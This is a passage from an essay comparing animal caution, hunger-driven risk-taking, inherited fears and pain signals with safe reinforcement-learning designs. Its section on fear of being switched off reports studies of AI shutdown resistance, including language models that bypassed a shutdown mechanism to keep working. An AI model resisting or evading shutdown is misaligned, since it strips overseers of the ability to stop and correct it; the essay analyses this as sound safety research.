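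The model explains more than the simple rule does, but researchers rarely know where an animal's thresholds are, and without them the model can fit almost any preference. Houston and Rosenström conclude that there is no simple general account of these preferences, based on either evolutionary advantage or how animals make decisions.

### Variance preferences as a by-product

An animal may avoid variable rewards without any mechanism for doing so. For example, suppose a learner is designed to maximize its average reward and always picks the option with the higher estimated value. One option always gives 1, and the other gives 0 or 2 with equal chance. The learner starts with the correct estimate of 1 for both, tries the variable option, and updates its estimate with a learning rate of 0.5. If it gets 0, the estimate drops to 0.5, so it switches to the safe option and never returns. If it gets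 2, the estimate rises to 1.5 and it tries the variable option again. But the estimate always stays below 2, so the next 0 will halve it to less than 1 and the learner will switch permanently to the safe option.

Houston and Rosenström call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that sits on a hot stove and then avoids warm ones too. The avoidance trap in the mouse model works the same way. *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules* (Buchkremer and Reinhold, 2010) similarly found that preferences about variance can emerge from decision rules that are good at maximising the rate of food intake. So an RL agent that avoids a variable reward hasn't necessarily learned to be careful.

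Perception may also contribute. De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues (2021), in *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, trained black garden ants to associate one scent with a medium sugar solution (0.55 molar) and another with a solution that alternated between weak (0.1 molar) and strong (1.0 molar). When given a choice, 58 of 64 ants chose the scent of the steady solution. When the researchers raised the strong solution to 1.5 molar, the variable option was about 45% sweeter on average, but 48 of 64 ants still avoided it.

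De Agrò and colleagues suggest that ants perceive sweetness in ratios, so the drop from 0.55 to 0.1 seems larger than the rise from 0.55 to 1.5. If so, ants should value the variable option at its geometric mean, which is only √(0.1 × 1.5) = 0.39. As predicted, ants had no clear preference between a steady 0.3 and an alternation of 0.1 and 0.9, whose geometric mean is also 0.3. But they also had no clear preference when the variable option had the higher geometric mean, so the explanation only partly fits the results. Houston and Rosenström object more generally that such accounts assume, without evidence, that an animal averages its perceptions.

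The ants' caution is also hard to justify as a defence against starvation. Workers share what they collect with the colony, so one ant's bad trip makes little difference.

Animals almost always prefer variable waiting times to fixed ones. In *Preferences for Fixed and Variable Food Sources*, Bateson and Kacelnik (1995) gave starlings a choice between food after 20 seconds and the same amount after either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds. The birds preferred the variable delay, although it was longer on average.

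Bateson explains this preference by how the birds may calculate a rate. Suppose one option brings a seed after 10 seconds and the other after 5 or 15 seconds, equally often. Dividing the average amount by the average delay gives 0.1 seeds per second for both. But if a bird calculates the rate for each wait and then averages those rates, the variable option gives (1/5 + 1/15)/2 = 0.13 seeds per second and looks better. The energy budget rule doesn't obviously explain such a consistent preference.

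### The price of danger

The second line of research starts with a patch of food that runs down as an animal eats. In 1988, the ecologist Joel Brown proposed that the animal should leave when its harvest rate no longer covers three costs:

H = C + P + MOC

H is the harvest rate at which the animal leaves a food patch, C is the energy it spends foraging, P is the cost of exposure to predators, and MOC is the missed opportunity cost, meaning what it could gain by doing something else.

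The predation cost follows from what the animal stands to lose. Let F be the value of its future if it survives, F′ the amount that one more seed adds to that value, and μ (no longer a mean) the chance per minute that a predator kills it. Another minute in the patch brings a net gain of H − C seeds, worth (H − C)F′, and an expected loss of μF. If the animal has nothing better to do, it should leave when the two are equal, which gives

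P = μF/F′

A foraging animal requires a larger food reward to accept a risk when a predator is more likely to attack, when the animal's future prospects are better, and when it needs food less.

Suppose an animal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying during each minute of foraging. A well-fed animal's future is worth 1, and another seed adds 0.00002 to it. A hungry animal's future is worth 0.8, but another seed adds 0.0004. The well-fed animal therefore needs 5 seeds a minute to make up for the danger, while the hungry one needs 0.2. If foraging also uses up the equivalent of 1 seed a minute for each animal, the well-fed one leaves when its harvest falls to 6 seeds a minute and the hungry one stays until its harvest falls to 1.2.

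Researchers can measure this without watching the animal. They mix a known quantity of seeds into a tray of soil and count what is left after a night or a day. Digging gets less productive as seeds become scarce, so the number left, called the giving-up density, reflects the harvest rate at which the animal quit. If a minute of digging yields a tenth of the remaining seeds, the well-fed animal in the example leaves 60 seeds and the hungry one 12. In a tray with no danger, both would leave 10. The difference in seeds left between a safe tray and an exposed one therefore measures how much the danger matters to the animal.

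Brown tested the method with four species of desert rodents in Arizona, using 3 grams of millet in 3 litres of soil and identifying the visitors by their footprints. Giving-up densities differed consistently between species and between trays under bushes and in the open. In a large aviary, Burt Kotler, Brown and Oren Hasson later found that gerbils gave up at higher harvest rates when owls were present and when the light was brighter. Brown and Kotler concluded in a 2004 review that predation can be the largest drawback of foraging, and that small changes in habitat can alter its effect considerably.

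A single tray can't show why an animal left seeds behind. The animal may be afraid, digging may be tiring, or there may be better food nearby. Placing trays in pairs close together helps, because digging effort and other available food should be similar for both. Even then, the trays measure how much food an animal will give up to avoid danger, which may be too much or too little if the predators have recently changed.

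### Hunger and danger

Brown's formula predicts that hungry animals will accept more danger. Biologists call the general idea asset protection, because an animal in good condition has more to lose and less to gain from taking risks. A competing hypothesis predicts the opposite, because a strong, well-fed animal is better at escaping and so can go to places that are too dangerous for a weak one.

On average, the evidence favours asset protection. *Poor diets spur risky choices* (Falborg, 2020) reports a meta-analysis by Nicholas Moran and colleagues of 128 experiments on more than 100 species. Researchers gave animals a better or worse diet, then tested how they explored unfamiliar places or responded to predators, among other things. Animals on the poorer diet were about 26% more willing to take risks.

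The evidence that hungry animals accept more danger from predators is much more consistent than the evidence that they gamble on variable rewards, perhaps because the prediction needs fewer assumptions. Food is worth more to a hungry animal even when it isn't near a survival threshold. Thirsty mice likewise learned to keep running for water while the "monster" charged.

However, the 26% is an average of very different measurements of behaviour, not of deaths. A starving animal may also be slower to escape, which would mean it takes more risks when each one is most likely to kill it. Taking those risks can still be worthwhile, but only because the animal would otherwise starve.

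### Agents with internal needs

Homeostatic RL gives an artificial agent something like hunger. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set out the best-known version in 2014. The agent has an internal state h, such as its energy level, and a set point h*. Its drive D measures how far it is from the set point, and its reward is the reduction in drive:

D(h) = (h* − h)²

r = D(h before) − D(h after)

(The full model covers several needs at once and allows other exponents.) The agent can't earn unlimited reward by oscillating between hunger and satiety, because any increase in drive costs as much as the later decrease brings back. With a discount factor γ, the rewards over a lifetime add up to

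D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

D₀ is the drive at the start, which the agent can't change, so maximising reward means staying close to the set point.

Defining reward as the reduction in drive reproduces the effect of hunger on risk-taking. Suppose the set point is 10 and drive is the squared distance from it. Three units of food reduce the drive of an agent at level 2 from 64 to 25, a reward of 39. At level 7, the same food reduces it from 9 to 0, a reward of 9. If the danger of getting the food carries an expected penalty of 20, the hungrier agent goes for it and the other stays put.

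A homeostatic agent of this kind doesn't reproduce the energy budget rule. Suppose that at level 2 it must choose between three units of food for certain and an even chance of none or six. The certain option brings a reward of 39, while the gamble brings 0 or 60, an average of 30, so the agent takes the certain option. The gap is 9 at every level of hunger, because a squared drive lowers the average reward by the variance in food. Now suppose the agent must reach level 7 by nightfall to survive. The certain option takes it only to level 5, so it dies, while the gamble gives it an even chance of reaching 8. The agent therefore becomes bolder about danger as it gets hungrier, but never gambles on food unless the designer adds the survival threshold to its model of the world or its reward.

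Ordinary RL agents already face a version of Brown's predation cost if death ends the episode, because a chance μ of dying lowers the agent's expected return by μ times the value of its future. This loss shrinks when the agent's prospects get worse, as it did for the curious agent that jumped off a cliff once it had explored everything else. A Lagrange multiplier also penalizes harm, but the penalty changes with how much harm the agent has recently caused, not with what the agent needs.

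### What a budget would mean for an artificial agent

A robot's nearest equivalent of an energy budget is its battery. A robot that has to get back to its charger faces almost the same problem as the bird, because it has to meet a requirement in a limited time and its routes differ in how reliably they get it there. To follow the energy budget rule, its state would need to include its charge and the remaining time, because the same route can be right at 50% charge and wrong at 10%.

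But most robots can survive a flat battery, because someone can collect and recharge them, whereas a robot that tries a steep shortcut to save power may wreck itself. Gambling makes sense only if running out of power is about as bad as losing the gamble, as it might be for a rover on another planet. A robot can also reduce the power it needs by shutting down its instruments or waiting for help, much as a hummingbird saves energy by going torpid. A designer should probably provide these options before considering any gambles.

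The bird is also the one harmed if its gamble fails. A delivery robot that cuts through a crowd because its battery is low endangers other people. An agent's need could reasonably affect how much time, energy or reward it risks, but it shouldn't raise the limit on harm to others.

Designers can also lead an agent to take desperate risks by accident. Any reward that depends on reaching a fixed target creates the same incentive as the bird's survival threshold. Suppose an agent earns 1 for making ten deliveries by the end of the day and 0 otherwise. If its usual pace would bring it to nine, it would earn nothing, so it should switch to a faster but less reliable way of working. With the numbers from the first table, switching would raise its chance of success from 16% to 40%. Rewarding each delivery removes this incentive, because nine deliveries then earn almost as much as ten.

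A limit on harm can have the same effect if the penalty depends only on whether the agent exceeds it. With a limit of 25, an agent receives the same penalty for 26 units of harm as for 100, so once it has exceeded the limit, it has no reason to be careful for the rest of the episode. A constant penalty for each unit of harm avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within the limit.

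Gambling is easiest to defend when missing the threshold is itself a serious harm and every option is dangerous. An agent that minimises its total chance of disaster will then choose the variable option for the same reason as the starving bird, without a special rule for desperate situations. But it needs an accurate estimate of how dangerous the less variable option is, because an agent that wrongly believes it is about to fail will take an unnecessary gamble.

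## Safety knowledge that comes from ancestors and companions

A hungry bird needs some estimate of the danger from hawks to weigh that danger against food, and it can't get one by letting hawks attack it. Part of the estimate comes from evolution, through responses that an animal has before anything has hurt it. An animal can also learn from its companions by watching what frightens them and what they eat without being harmed.

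### Defences that need no injury

Laboratory mice run or freeze when a dark disc on a screen above them expands like the outline of a diving bird. Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister introduced this "looming" test for mice in 2013. *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response* notes that zebrafish and locusts respond to looming too. According to *The neural circuits of innate fear*, a 2016 review, mice can react within 250 milliseconds.

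An expanding shape is a good cue for an inherited defence because it works for attackers of any size. An object of width D at distance d fills an angle of about D/d. If it approaches at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of Dv/d². Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives

time to contact = (D/d) / (Dv/d²) = d/v

An animal could estimate when an approaching object will arrive by dividing the angle the object fills in its view by the rate at which that angle grows. The object's width cancels out, and the animal doesn't need to know what the object is or how far away it is. For example, a hawk 1 m across, 20 m away and closing at 10 m per second fills 0.05 radians, and the angle grows by 0.025 radians per second, so the hawk will arrive in 2 seconds. Mice may use something simpler, such as the speed of expansion alone.

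The direction of the threat also matters. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice fled to a refuge in 75% of 56 trials when the disc was overhead, typically after 0.45 seconds. When the disc was to one side, they fled in 53% of 68 trials, typically after 1.79 seconds, and often slowed down first. A possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that things overhead are usually more dangerous than things at ground level. Individual mice also differ. *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* reports that of 58 mice that had never seen the overhead disc, some fled and then froze, while others froze at once.

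It is harder to show that experience plays no part. Even a mouse that has never seen the disc has seen hands and cage lids move above it. In *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, 11 of 12 mice didn't flee at 16 days old, a few days after their eyes had opened. But four of the mice froze, and mice move slowly at that age, so they may have recognised the threat before they could run from it. The response could also be inherited but develop later, as adult teeth do.

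Predator odours also trigger inherited defences. Rats avoid a compound in carnivore urine without learning to, and Daniel Ferrero and colleagues (2011) found that lion urine repelled rats less after they removed the compound. Laboratory mice seem to freeze more at a looming disc than at a predator's odour. *The neural circuits of innate fear* suggests that freezing may hide a mouse from birds, which hunt by sight. An odour is also a vaguer warning, because the predator may have left hours ago.

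### Fears that are easy to learn

Evolution can also make an animal quick to learn a fear without giving it the fear itself. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink flavoured water while each lick set off a light and a click. Rats that then became ill avoided the flavour but not the light and click, while rats that got a shock instead did the reverse.

With one learning rate per cue, the Rescorla-Wagner rule can't reproduce both results. It needs a separate rate for each combination of cue and outcome:

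V ← V + α(cue, outcome) × (R − V)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.8 for flavour and illness but 0.05 for flavour and shock. One illness then raises the predicted threat to 0.8, while it would take about 31 shocks to do the same. The rates act as a prior about which things cause which kinds of harm.

Rhesus monkeys show a similar readiness when they learn by watching. Monkeys raised in a laboratory usually don't fear snakes. In 1984, Susan Mineka and colleagues let six of them watch their wild-reared parents react fearfully to real and toy snakes. Five acquired a strong fear, which had not clearly faded three months later. Michael Cook and Mineka (1990) then edited videos so that a monkey seemed to panic at either toy snakes or artificial flowers. The monkeys that watched learned to fear the snakes but not the flowers. Monkeys learned equally well to use either image as a cue for food, so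 the flowers weren't simply harder to notice.

The human evidence is less clear. Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues (2017) found that pictures of spiders and snakes increased six-month-old infants' arousal, but arousal could reflect interest rather than fear. Arne Öhman and colleagues paired pictures with electric shocks and reported that adults' learned fear of snakes and spiders lasted longer than their learned fear of neutral pictures. Graham Davey objected that adults already believe snakes are dangerous and so expect a shock to follow them. This objection applies much less to monkeys that grew up without snakes.

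### What companions can teach

Learning from a companion's fear is safer than learning from an attack, but it can spread mistakes. Eberhard Curio and colleagues (1978) showed an owl to one blackbird while a second blackbird watched the first one's alarm but could see only a harmless honeyeater. The second bird learned to mob the honeyeater, and the behavior passed from bird to bird along a chain of six. Blackbirds also learned to mob a plastic bottle this way.

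Watching calm companions can prevent an animal from learning a fear. Mineka and Cook (1986) first let monkeys watch another monkey behave calmly around snakes. Most of them didn't become afraid of snakes when they later watched a monkey that was.

Companions also provide evidence about food. Bennett Galef and Stephen Wigmore (1983) found that rats preferred a flavoured food after meeting a companion that had just eaten it. Suppose a new food has a 1% chance of being a poison that quickly kills half the rats that eat it. One companion that survives eating it lowers that chance to about 0.5%, and five lower it to about 0.03%. Copying companions protects rats less against slow poison, since Galef and colleagues found that rats copied a companion's diet even when the companion was ill.

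Social evidence may also explain why some of the most innovative species are wary of new things, even though animals have to handle something new before they can find a use for it. Many innovative animals avoid new objects and foods at first, and approach once they have seen an experienced companion do so. They can then save their exploring for things that another animal has already tried. This pattern seems especially common in species that live long and reproduce slowly. Captive animals are generally bolder than wild ones, partly because they can learn from their human keepers what is safe.

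A companion probably helps only if it knows something useful. ManyBirds found no clear benefit from company, but the companions presumably knew no more about the strange object than the birds being tested. For an artificial agent, the equivalent of a knowledgeable companion is a mentor or expert, such as the one that takes control in SAGE.

### The cost of an inherited defence

An animal with an inherited defence doesn't have to risk its life to learn it, but many earlier animals died while the defence was spreading. J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1957 how to estimate that number. Suppose a tendency to flee from looming shapes starts in a fraction p₀ of a population of size N, and animals without it are slightly more likely to die in each generation. In the simplest genetic case, the extra deaths by the time almost every animal has the tendency come to about

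N × ln(1/p₀)

In a population of 10,000 where one animal in 1,000 has the tendency at first, this takes about 69,000 deaths. With a survival advantage of 1%, they occur over roughly 1,150 generations. Doubling the advantage halves the time but leaves the number of deaths about the same.

A newborn mouse is therefore a poor comparison for an RL agent that starts with random settings. A fairer comparison is an agent that has already practised in simulation or on expendable machines. The comparison should include failures during practice, even if they used only computing time, because they show how much experience the agent's safety required.

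### Instinct networks

Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, built an agent with two neural networks. A policy network learns by RL during the agent's life. An instinct network changes only between generations, by mutation and selection. Both networks propose a movement, and the instinct network also sets a number s between 0 and 1 for each direction:

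final action = s × policy's action + (1 − s) × instinct's action

Suppose the policy outputs a move of 0.1 to the right, towards a hazard, while the instinct network outputs a move of 0.05 to the left and sets s to 0.2. The result is (0.2 × 0.1) − (0.8 × 0.05) = −0.02, a small step to the left.

Each generation had 480 agents, which had to learn to reach four goals in an arena with four forbidden zones. Every step in a zone cost 10 points. The best tenth became parents, and their offspring inherited the parents' starting settings but nothing the parents had learned. Grbic and Risi then let evolved and unevolved agents learn for about 4,000 steps:

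| Agent | Average violations | Goal score (closer to 0 is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved with an instinct network | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Evolved without one | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| Ordinary RL, not evolved | 75.9 | −13.3 |
| Evolved, instinct network switched off | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| Evolved instinct, random policy | 33.4 | −13.7 |

The agents that evolved without an instinct network were just as safe but much worse at reaching the goals. The instinct network therefore helped mainly by letting the agent learn something useful while staying safe. It needed an evolved policy to work well, since with a random policy it only cut violations by a little more than half.

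The test was also fairly easy. The hazards stayed where they had been during evolution, and both networks received the agent's coordinates, so they could have encoded a map of this particular arena. Grbic and Risi don't report the total number of violations during evolution. If the first generation broke the rules as often as the ordinary RL agent, that generation alone committed about 73,000 violations.

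Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, replaced evolution with practice on a single task. They trained a policy to reach a goal with no hazards present, froze it, and added 24 hazards. Then they trained an instinct network to keep this reckless policy out of trouble, with the reward

r = (1 − 100h) × m × 15 × progress towards the goal

Here h is 1 in a hazard and 0 elsewhere, and m is the policy's share of control. With m = 1 and progress of 0.02, the reward is 0.3 on safe ground and −29.7 in a hazard. When m is 0, the reward is also 0, so the instinct network gains no reward by taking over where there is no danger. Oddly, the reward is positive when the agent moves away from the goal inside a hazard, because the formula multiplies two negative numbers.

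The researchers then combined the trained instinct network with a new, random policy that had to learn to press the right button among eight randomly placed hazards. The median run had 608 collisions over about 64,500 episodes, about one per 100 episodes. Agents without an instinct network had far more collisions, including one that had practised on the first task. The agent with the instinct network moved more cautiously and earned slightly less reward. Its instinct network had also practised for about 64,500 episodes, and the paper doesn't count the collisions in them.

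### Learning to be safe before learning to explore

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, keep the safety policy and the exploring policy separate. In simulation, the agent first practises recovering from many different situations. Its safety policy earns 1 point for each step in a safe region, such as having the pole nearly upright in Cart-Pole. If the policy needs T steps to get there and then stays, its discounted total is

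G = γᵀ / (1 − γ)

The agent can therefore turn a predicted total into a predicted recovery time. With γ = 0.99, a total of 74 means about 30 steps, and a total of 49.5 means about 70.

The agent then starts learning a new policy for reaching goals. In Cart-Pole, the safety policy takes over when the predicted recovery time exceeds 70 steps and returns control when that time falls below 30. Both predictions use the average of the worst 10% of cases, as CVaR does. The best Cart-Pole version also switches when the agent is likely to come too close to a failure.

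The protected agent failed at most 27 times in any run of 500,000 steps in Cart-Pole, and at most 7 times in any run of a million steps with a simulated drone. Some runs had no failures, while a standard agent without protection failed far more often. But the protected Cart-Pole agent reached only about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for the standard one, partly because the safety policy kept it away from goals near the edge. When the safety policy took over at 30 steps instead of 70, the failures disappeared, but the agent reached very few goals.

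The quality of the practice made a large difference. One of the four Cart-Pole safety policies allowed no failures in three runs, while the worst allowed more than 25. The safety policy was in control at every Cart-Pole failure, so the agent had detected the danger, but too late. Before a typical failure, the predictions of the danger networks differed widely, which suggests that the policy had practised too little in such situations. Practice took 2 million steps for Cart-Pole and 2.5 million for the drone. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues don't report how often the agents failed during this practice.

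### Pain in a body that wears out

Practice across many bodies can't show an agent how its own body differs from the others. Maass (2026) asks what a pain signal adds here in *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (nociception is the detection of actual or possible damage to the body). People with Charcot arthropathy have the same inherited defences as everyone else, but they have lost feeling in a joint and keep loading it after an injury.

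Maass's main example is a simulated floor layer with a wearing knee. Bodies differ in their resistance to wear, κ, and heavy work wears the knee in proportion to 1/κ. A worker can't find out its own κ safely, because the effects of a high and a low κ differ only once the knee has worn. Each year it divides its time among eight kinds of work by solving

maximise Σ aⱼŷⱼ subject to Σ aⱼĉⱼ ≤ τ

Here aⱼ is the share of time for job j, ŷⱼ is the output the worker expects from the job, ĉⱼ is the pain the worker expects from it, and τ is the most pain the worker will accept.

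The knee hurts only during work that loads it, and the worker expects no pain from work it hasn't tried. Suppose laying floors on its knees, which produces 100 units with a knee load of 90, has become too painful. The worker switches to laying carpet, which produces 90 units with a load of 75, because it has no record of pain from that work. If it then forgets the pain of laying floors, it goes back to laying them. Workers that felt pain but remembered only the latest year returned to heavy work 6.6 times on average, while workers that remembered longer never did.

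Maass compared the alternatives on the same 2,000 simulated bodies, and separately trained agents across many bodies with RL:

| Worker | Age when work ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Works at full effort, feels nothing | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Feels pain, remembers only the latest year | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Feels pain and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |
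| Trained across bodies, feels nothing | 59.2 | 33.4 |
| Trained across bodies, feels and remembers | 59.9 | 32.9 |

Feeling pain without lasting memory added about one year of work, and memory added most of the remaining gain. With both pain and memory, 69% of the bodies worked longer and none stopped earlier. The bodies that would otherwise have had to stop before retirement gained 6.3 years on average. However, about 23% of bodies produced less over their careers. A worker that forgot even the latest year gained nothing, because it made every decision as if no work hurt.

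For agents that had trained across many bodies, the same signal added only 0.65 years and reduced output by 0.54. These agents had already learned to protect the knee, so the signal from it helped them less.

### When pain adds to a good prior

A simpler example from Maass shows that the signal's value depends on what the agent already knows. A life has 100 steps. Heavy work gives a reward of 1 per step and light work gives 0.75. After some point, heavy work starts to cause damage, and ten damaging steps end the agent's working life. If that point is always step 50, an ignorant agent works heavily for 60 steps and collects 60. An agent that feels the damage begin can switch to light work at step 60 and collect 60 + 40 × 0.75 = 90. An agent that has learned from earlier lives to switch at step 60 also collects 90 without the signal, so the signal adds 30 only for an agent that lacks this knowledge.

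Now let the point vary from body to body. If it can fall anywhere between steps 30 and 70, the signal is worth 3.3 more than the best fixed schedule. If it can fall anywhere in the life, the signal is worth 9.9 more. Its value to an ignorant agent hardly changes, staying between about 27 and 30. Maass writes the relation as

gain over the best schedule = (1 − χ) × gain over ignorance

where χ is the share of the gain over ignorance that the best schedule achieves without any signal.

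For the floor layer, χ is about 1.4, because the best schedule does better than feeling pain. Without any signal, one schedule fitted to other bodies kept workers going until 61.6, and another produced an output of 37.0. The formula then predicts a loss of about 1.8 years from using pain instead of the schedule. An agent that could use both could avoid that loss by ignoring the pain. The trained agents gained 0.65 years partly because the schedule they learned was worse than the best one.

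According to Maass, a pain signal is useful only if the danger is unpredictable for the individual, cheap to avoid and expensive to ignore. In a model where one incident makes another more likely, switching to gentler work pays if

c < (p⁺ − p)L

Here c is the output lost per month by switching, p and p⁺ are the monthly chances of an incident before and after the first one, and L is the output lost in an incident. If the chance rises from 1% to 14% and an incident loses two months' output, switching is worthwhile if it reduces normal output by less than 26%.

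Maass tested these conditions on three kinds of simulated machine. All three conditions held in a fleet where each machine had one kind of work it couldn't tolerate and the other kinds gave about the same reward. Trained machines with the full system were written off 15% of the time, compared with 55% without the signal and 53% without memory. For a rover whose wear followed directly from its load, caution without any signal added 181 months of service, and the signal added only 15 more.

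For a care robot that lifts patients, the signal alone extended service from 51.5 to 323 months, but adding memory reduced it to 289. The robot could already estimate how hard every activity would be on its body, including untried ones, from its motor signals and a known table of loads. It didn't need memory to find gentler work, and remembering its worst readings made it overcautious. In robots trained with RL, memory had no clear effect. Similarly, memory helped the floor layer less when the worker started with better estimates of how much untried work would hurt. An accurate prior can therefore replace memory, but the signal can still show how worn a particular body is.

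The benefit also depends on what the worker would otherwise do. When Maass limited every worker's kneeling time, the workers that felt and remembered pain stopped about a year earlier on average than those that felt nothing, and 44% of bodies lost working years. A simple limit can protect a body better than pain does if someone already knows which work is harmful.

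## Where the comparison between animals and agents fails

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues for borrowing from brains, partly because humans explore the world safely, but a designer may want something different from the caution that evolution produced. Evolution shaped animal caution for the animal's own ends, in particular surroundings. Feeling and remembering pain helped the simulated floor layer protect its own knee, whereas a company that sends a robot into people's homes will probably care more about protecting its customers than the robot.

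### Whom the caution protects

Brown's formula for the reward needed to justify danger, μF/F′, shows what can go wrong if a designer copies animal caution unchanged. Suppose each minute carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of destruction (μ) and one more unit of reward is worth 1 (F′). A new robot whose future (F) is worth 1,000 would need 0.1 units of reward for each dangerous minute. A robot due for scrapping, with a future worth 10, would need only 0.001, even if the danger was to a bystander.

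One reply is to replace F with the harm to the bystander. If that harm counts as 1,000, both robots require 0.1. The cost signal in constrained RL can also include harm to others, as long as someone can measure it. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures such harm for agents that write and run code, using short programs that check afterwards whether the agent damaged the user's files.

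Evolution has tuned a mouse's fear of hawks, but an agent inherits no comparable fear of damaging other people's files, so its designer would have to choose the starting estimate of danger, the learning rates and the size of the penalty. Some animals do avoid harming others. *Exploring rodent prosociality* describes a 2020 experiment by Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues in which rats chose between two levers. Both gave a sugar pellet, but one also shocked another rat, and the rats pressed that lever less. Their reluctance weakened when the harmful lever gave three pellets and the harmless one still gave one, so a designer would want a firmer limit on the harm an agent can do.

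### Caution suited to another place

Natural selection can favour a bold behaviour even when it kills more animals than a cautious one. Suppose a fifth of bold animals die young and the survivors raise three offspring each, while all cautious animals survive and raise two. The bold animals average 2.4 offspring, so boldness spreads, whereas a manufacturer would consider a robot design with the same losses a failure.

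Selection also fits caution to local dangers, and can do so quickly. In 2003, Australia's Northern Territory government moved 45 northern quolls, kitten-sized marsupials threatened by poisonous cane toads, to an island without toads, dingoes or cats. According to Science News' *In a conservation catch-22, efforts to save quolls might endanger them*, biologists tried to return some of the quolls' descendants to the mainland in 2016, but stopped after dingoes and feral cats killed many of them.

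In *The perils of paradise* (2018), Jolly, Webb and Phillips tested how quolls responded to the smell of these predators. Wild mainland quolls avoided it, but island quolls did not. The captive-born young of each group behaved like their parents, so the difference was probably inherited. The island population had lost its caution within 13 generations.

Jolly and Phillips, in *Rapid evolution in predator-free conservation havens and its effects on endangered species*, suggest that the island actively selected against caution. The population outgrew its food supply within four years, and a quoll that spent less time feeding so that it could watch for predators would have lost out to bolder ones. Some rough arithmetic supports this. Suppose nine in ten founders were wary and passed this on in the simplest way. If wary quolls raised 5% fewer young than bold ones, 82% of the population would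 still be wary after 13 generations. If they raised 30% fewer, only 8% would be. (Nobody measured the selection directly, and with 45 founders chance may also have played a part.)

Caution can also outlast the danger. The University of Cambridge reports that small ground finches kept fleeing unnecessarily for several generations after people had removed invasive predators from their islands. Fleeing takes time the birds could spend feeding and breeding.

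A designer has more control over training than evolution had over the quolls. Jolly and Phillips propose keeping a few predators in wildlife havens, or providing extra food to reduce competition. A designer can similarly keep rare dangers in the simulator and avoid rewarding speed alone. If nothing in the simulator can fall and the reward is deliveries per hour, training will remove any initial hesitation near edges. Any trained policy can lose its caution this way, whether or not that caution came from biology. Copying an animal's settings adds a further difficulty, because nobody has a full record of the conditions that produced them.

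### A model that fits may not be the mechanism

Similar behaviour can have different causes. *How to behave when marooned*, a review of island animals, lists suggested mechanisms for their behaviour but warns that studies have not necessarily demonstrated them. For example, chipmunks on an island in Lake Michigan are less vigilant than those on the mainland, but the mechanism is unknown. A designer would want to know whether the chipmunks inherit their low vigilance or learn it, because an inherited tendency corresponds to an agent's starting settings and a learned one to its updates.

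Computational models have the same problem. For example, a pessimistic prior and an aversion to risk explained the timid mice equally well. An engineer can reasonably reply that the true mechanism doesn't matter if a wrong model of a mouse still makes a robot safer. But if the model is wrong, the mouse's long evolutionary history is no evidence for the method, so the evidence has to come from tests on agents. Those tests have often used weak or untuned baselines, as the experiments with fear signals did.

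Even a correct model of an animal might not improve on an engineered method, because an engineered agent can have information that the animal lacks. A mouse may have to judge a strange object by how loud, bright or large it is, while a warehouse robot can store a list of every object in the building.

### Fear of being switched off

An animal has good reason to avoid anything that would kill it, but people need to be able to switch an agent off. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes the standard worry that, because continuing to operate is useful for almost any goal, a sufficiently goal-directed system may resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a system that prefers to keep operating may not be able to resist shutdown, and that it may have no such preference once its task is complete.

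An animal-like fear could give an agent more reason to resist being switched off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) distinguishes self-preservation as a means to other goals from self-preservation as an end in itself. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per delivery and has ten deliveries left. If it is switched off now, it loses 10 in reward, but if it is switched off after the last delivery, it loses nothing. If the designer adds a fear signal that subtracts 50 for being switched off, the agent has a reason to resist even after the last delivery.

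An agent could also learn such an aversion. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong described a robot that is more useful outdoors but that people have to stop and carry inside when it rains. Suppose it earns 1 for a day outdoors, 0.6 for a day indoors and nothing on a day when someone stops it. If it rains on half of all days, going out earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in. A robot with a Pavlovian system might also come to fear the person who carries it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some methods, including Q-learning, can avoid the bias toward staying in. Q-learning values each action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, even if someone then makes it do something else.

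There is some evidence that language models, the systems behind chatbots, resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three leading models of 2025 bypassed the shutdown and kept working in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three models by telling them exactly how to let the shutdown happen.

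The models may have been trying to finish the task, since nobody had told them that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also finds only weak evidence of self-preservation, from two studies that used artificial crises. Although these results don't show that the models fear for their own survival, they suggest that a strong drive to complete a task can be enough to cause trouble, which is a reason not to add a fear of shutdown as well.

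A designer can leave shutdown out of the fear signal and penalise only things such as collisions and falls. Thorstad draws a comparison with a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. An agent could similarly prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. The designer would still have to watch for drives that indirectly make the agent avoid shutdown. For example, an agent with a drive to keep its battery charged may treat being unplugged as a harm. Thorstad also warns that some technical solutions to the shutdown problem considerably reduce an agent's performance.

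### Novelty, refuge and probing in software

Agents built on language models mostly explore files, databases and websites. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it, and the model reads the result before choosing the next command. The ways animals explore safely have rough equivalents here, but each equivalent works differently.

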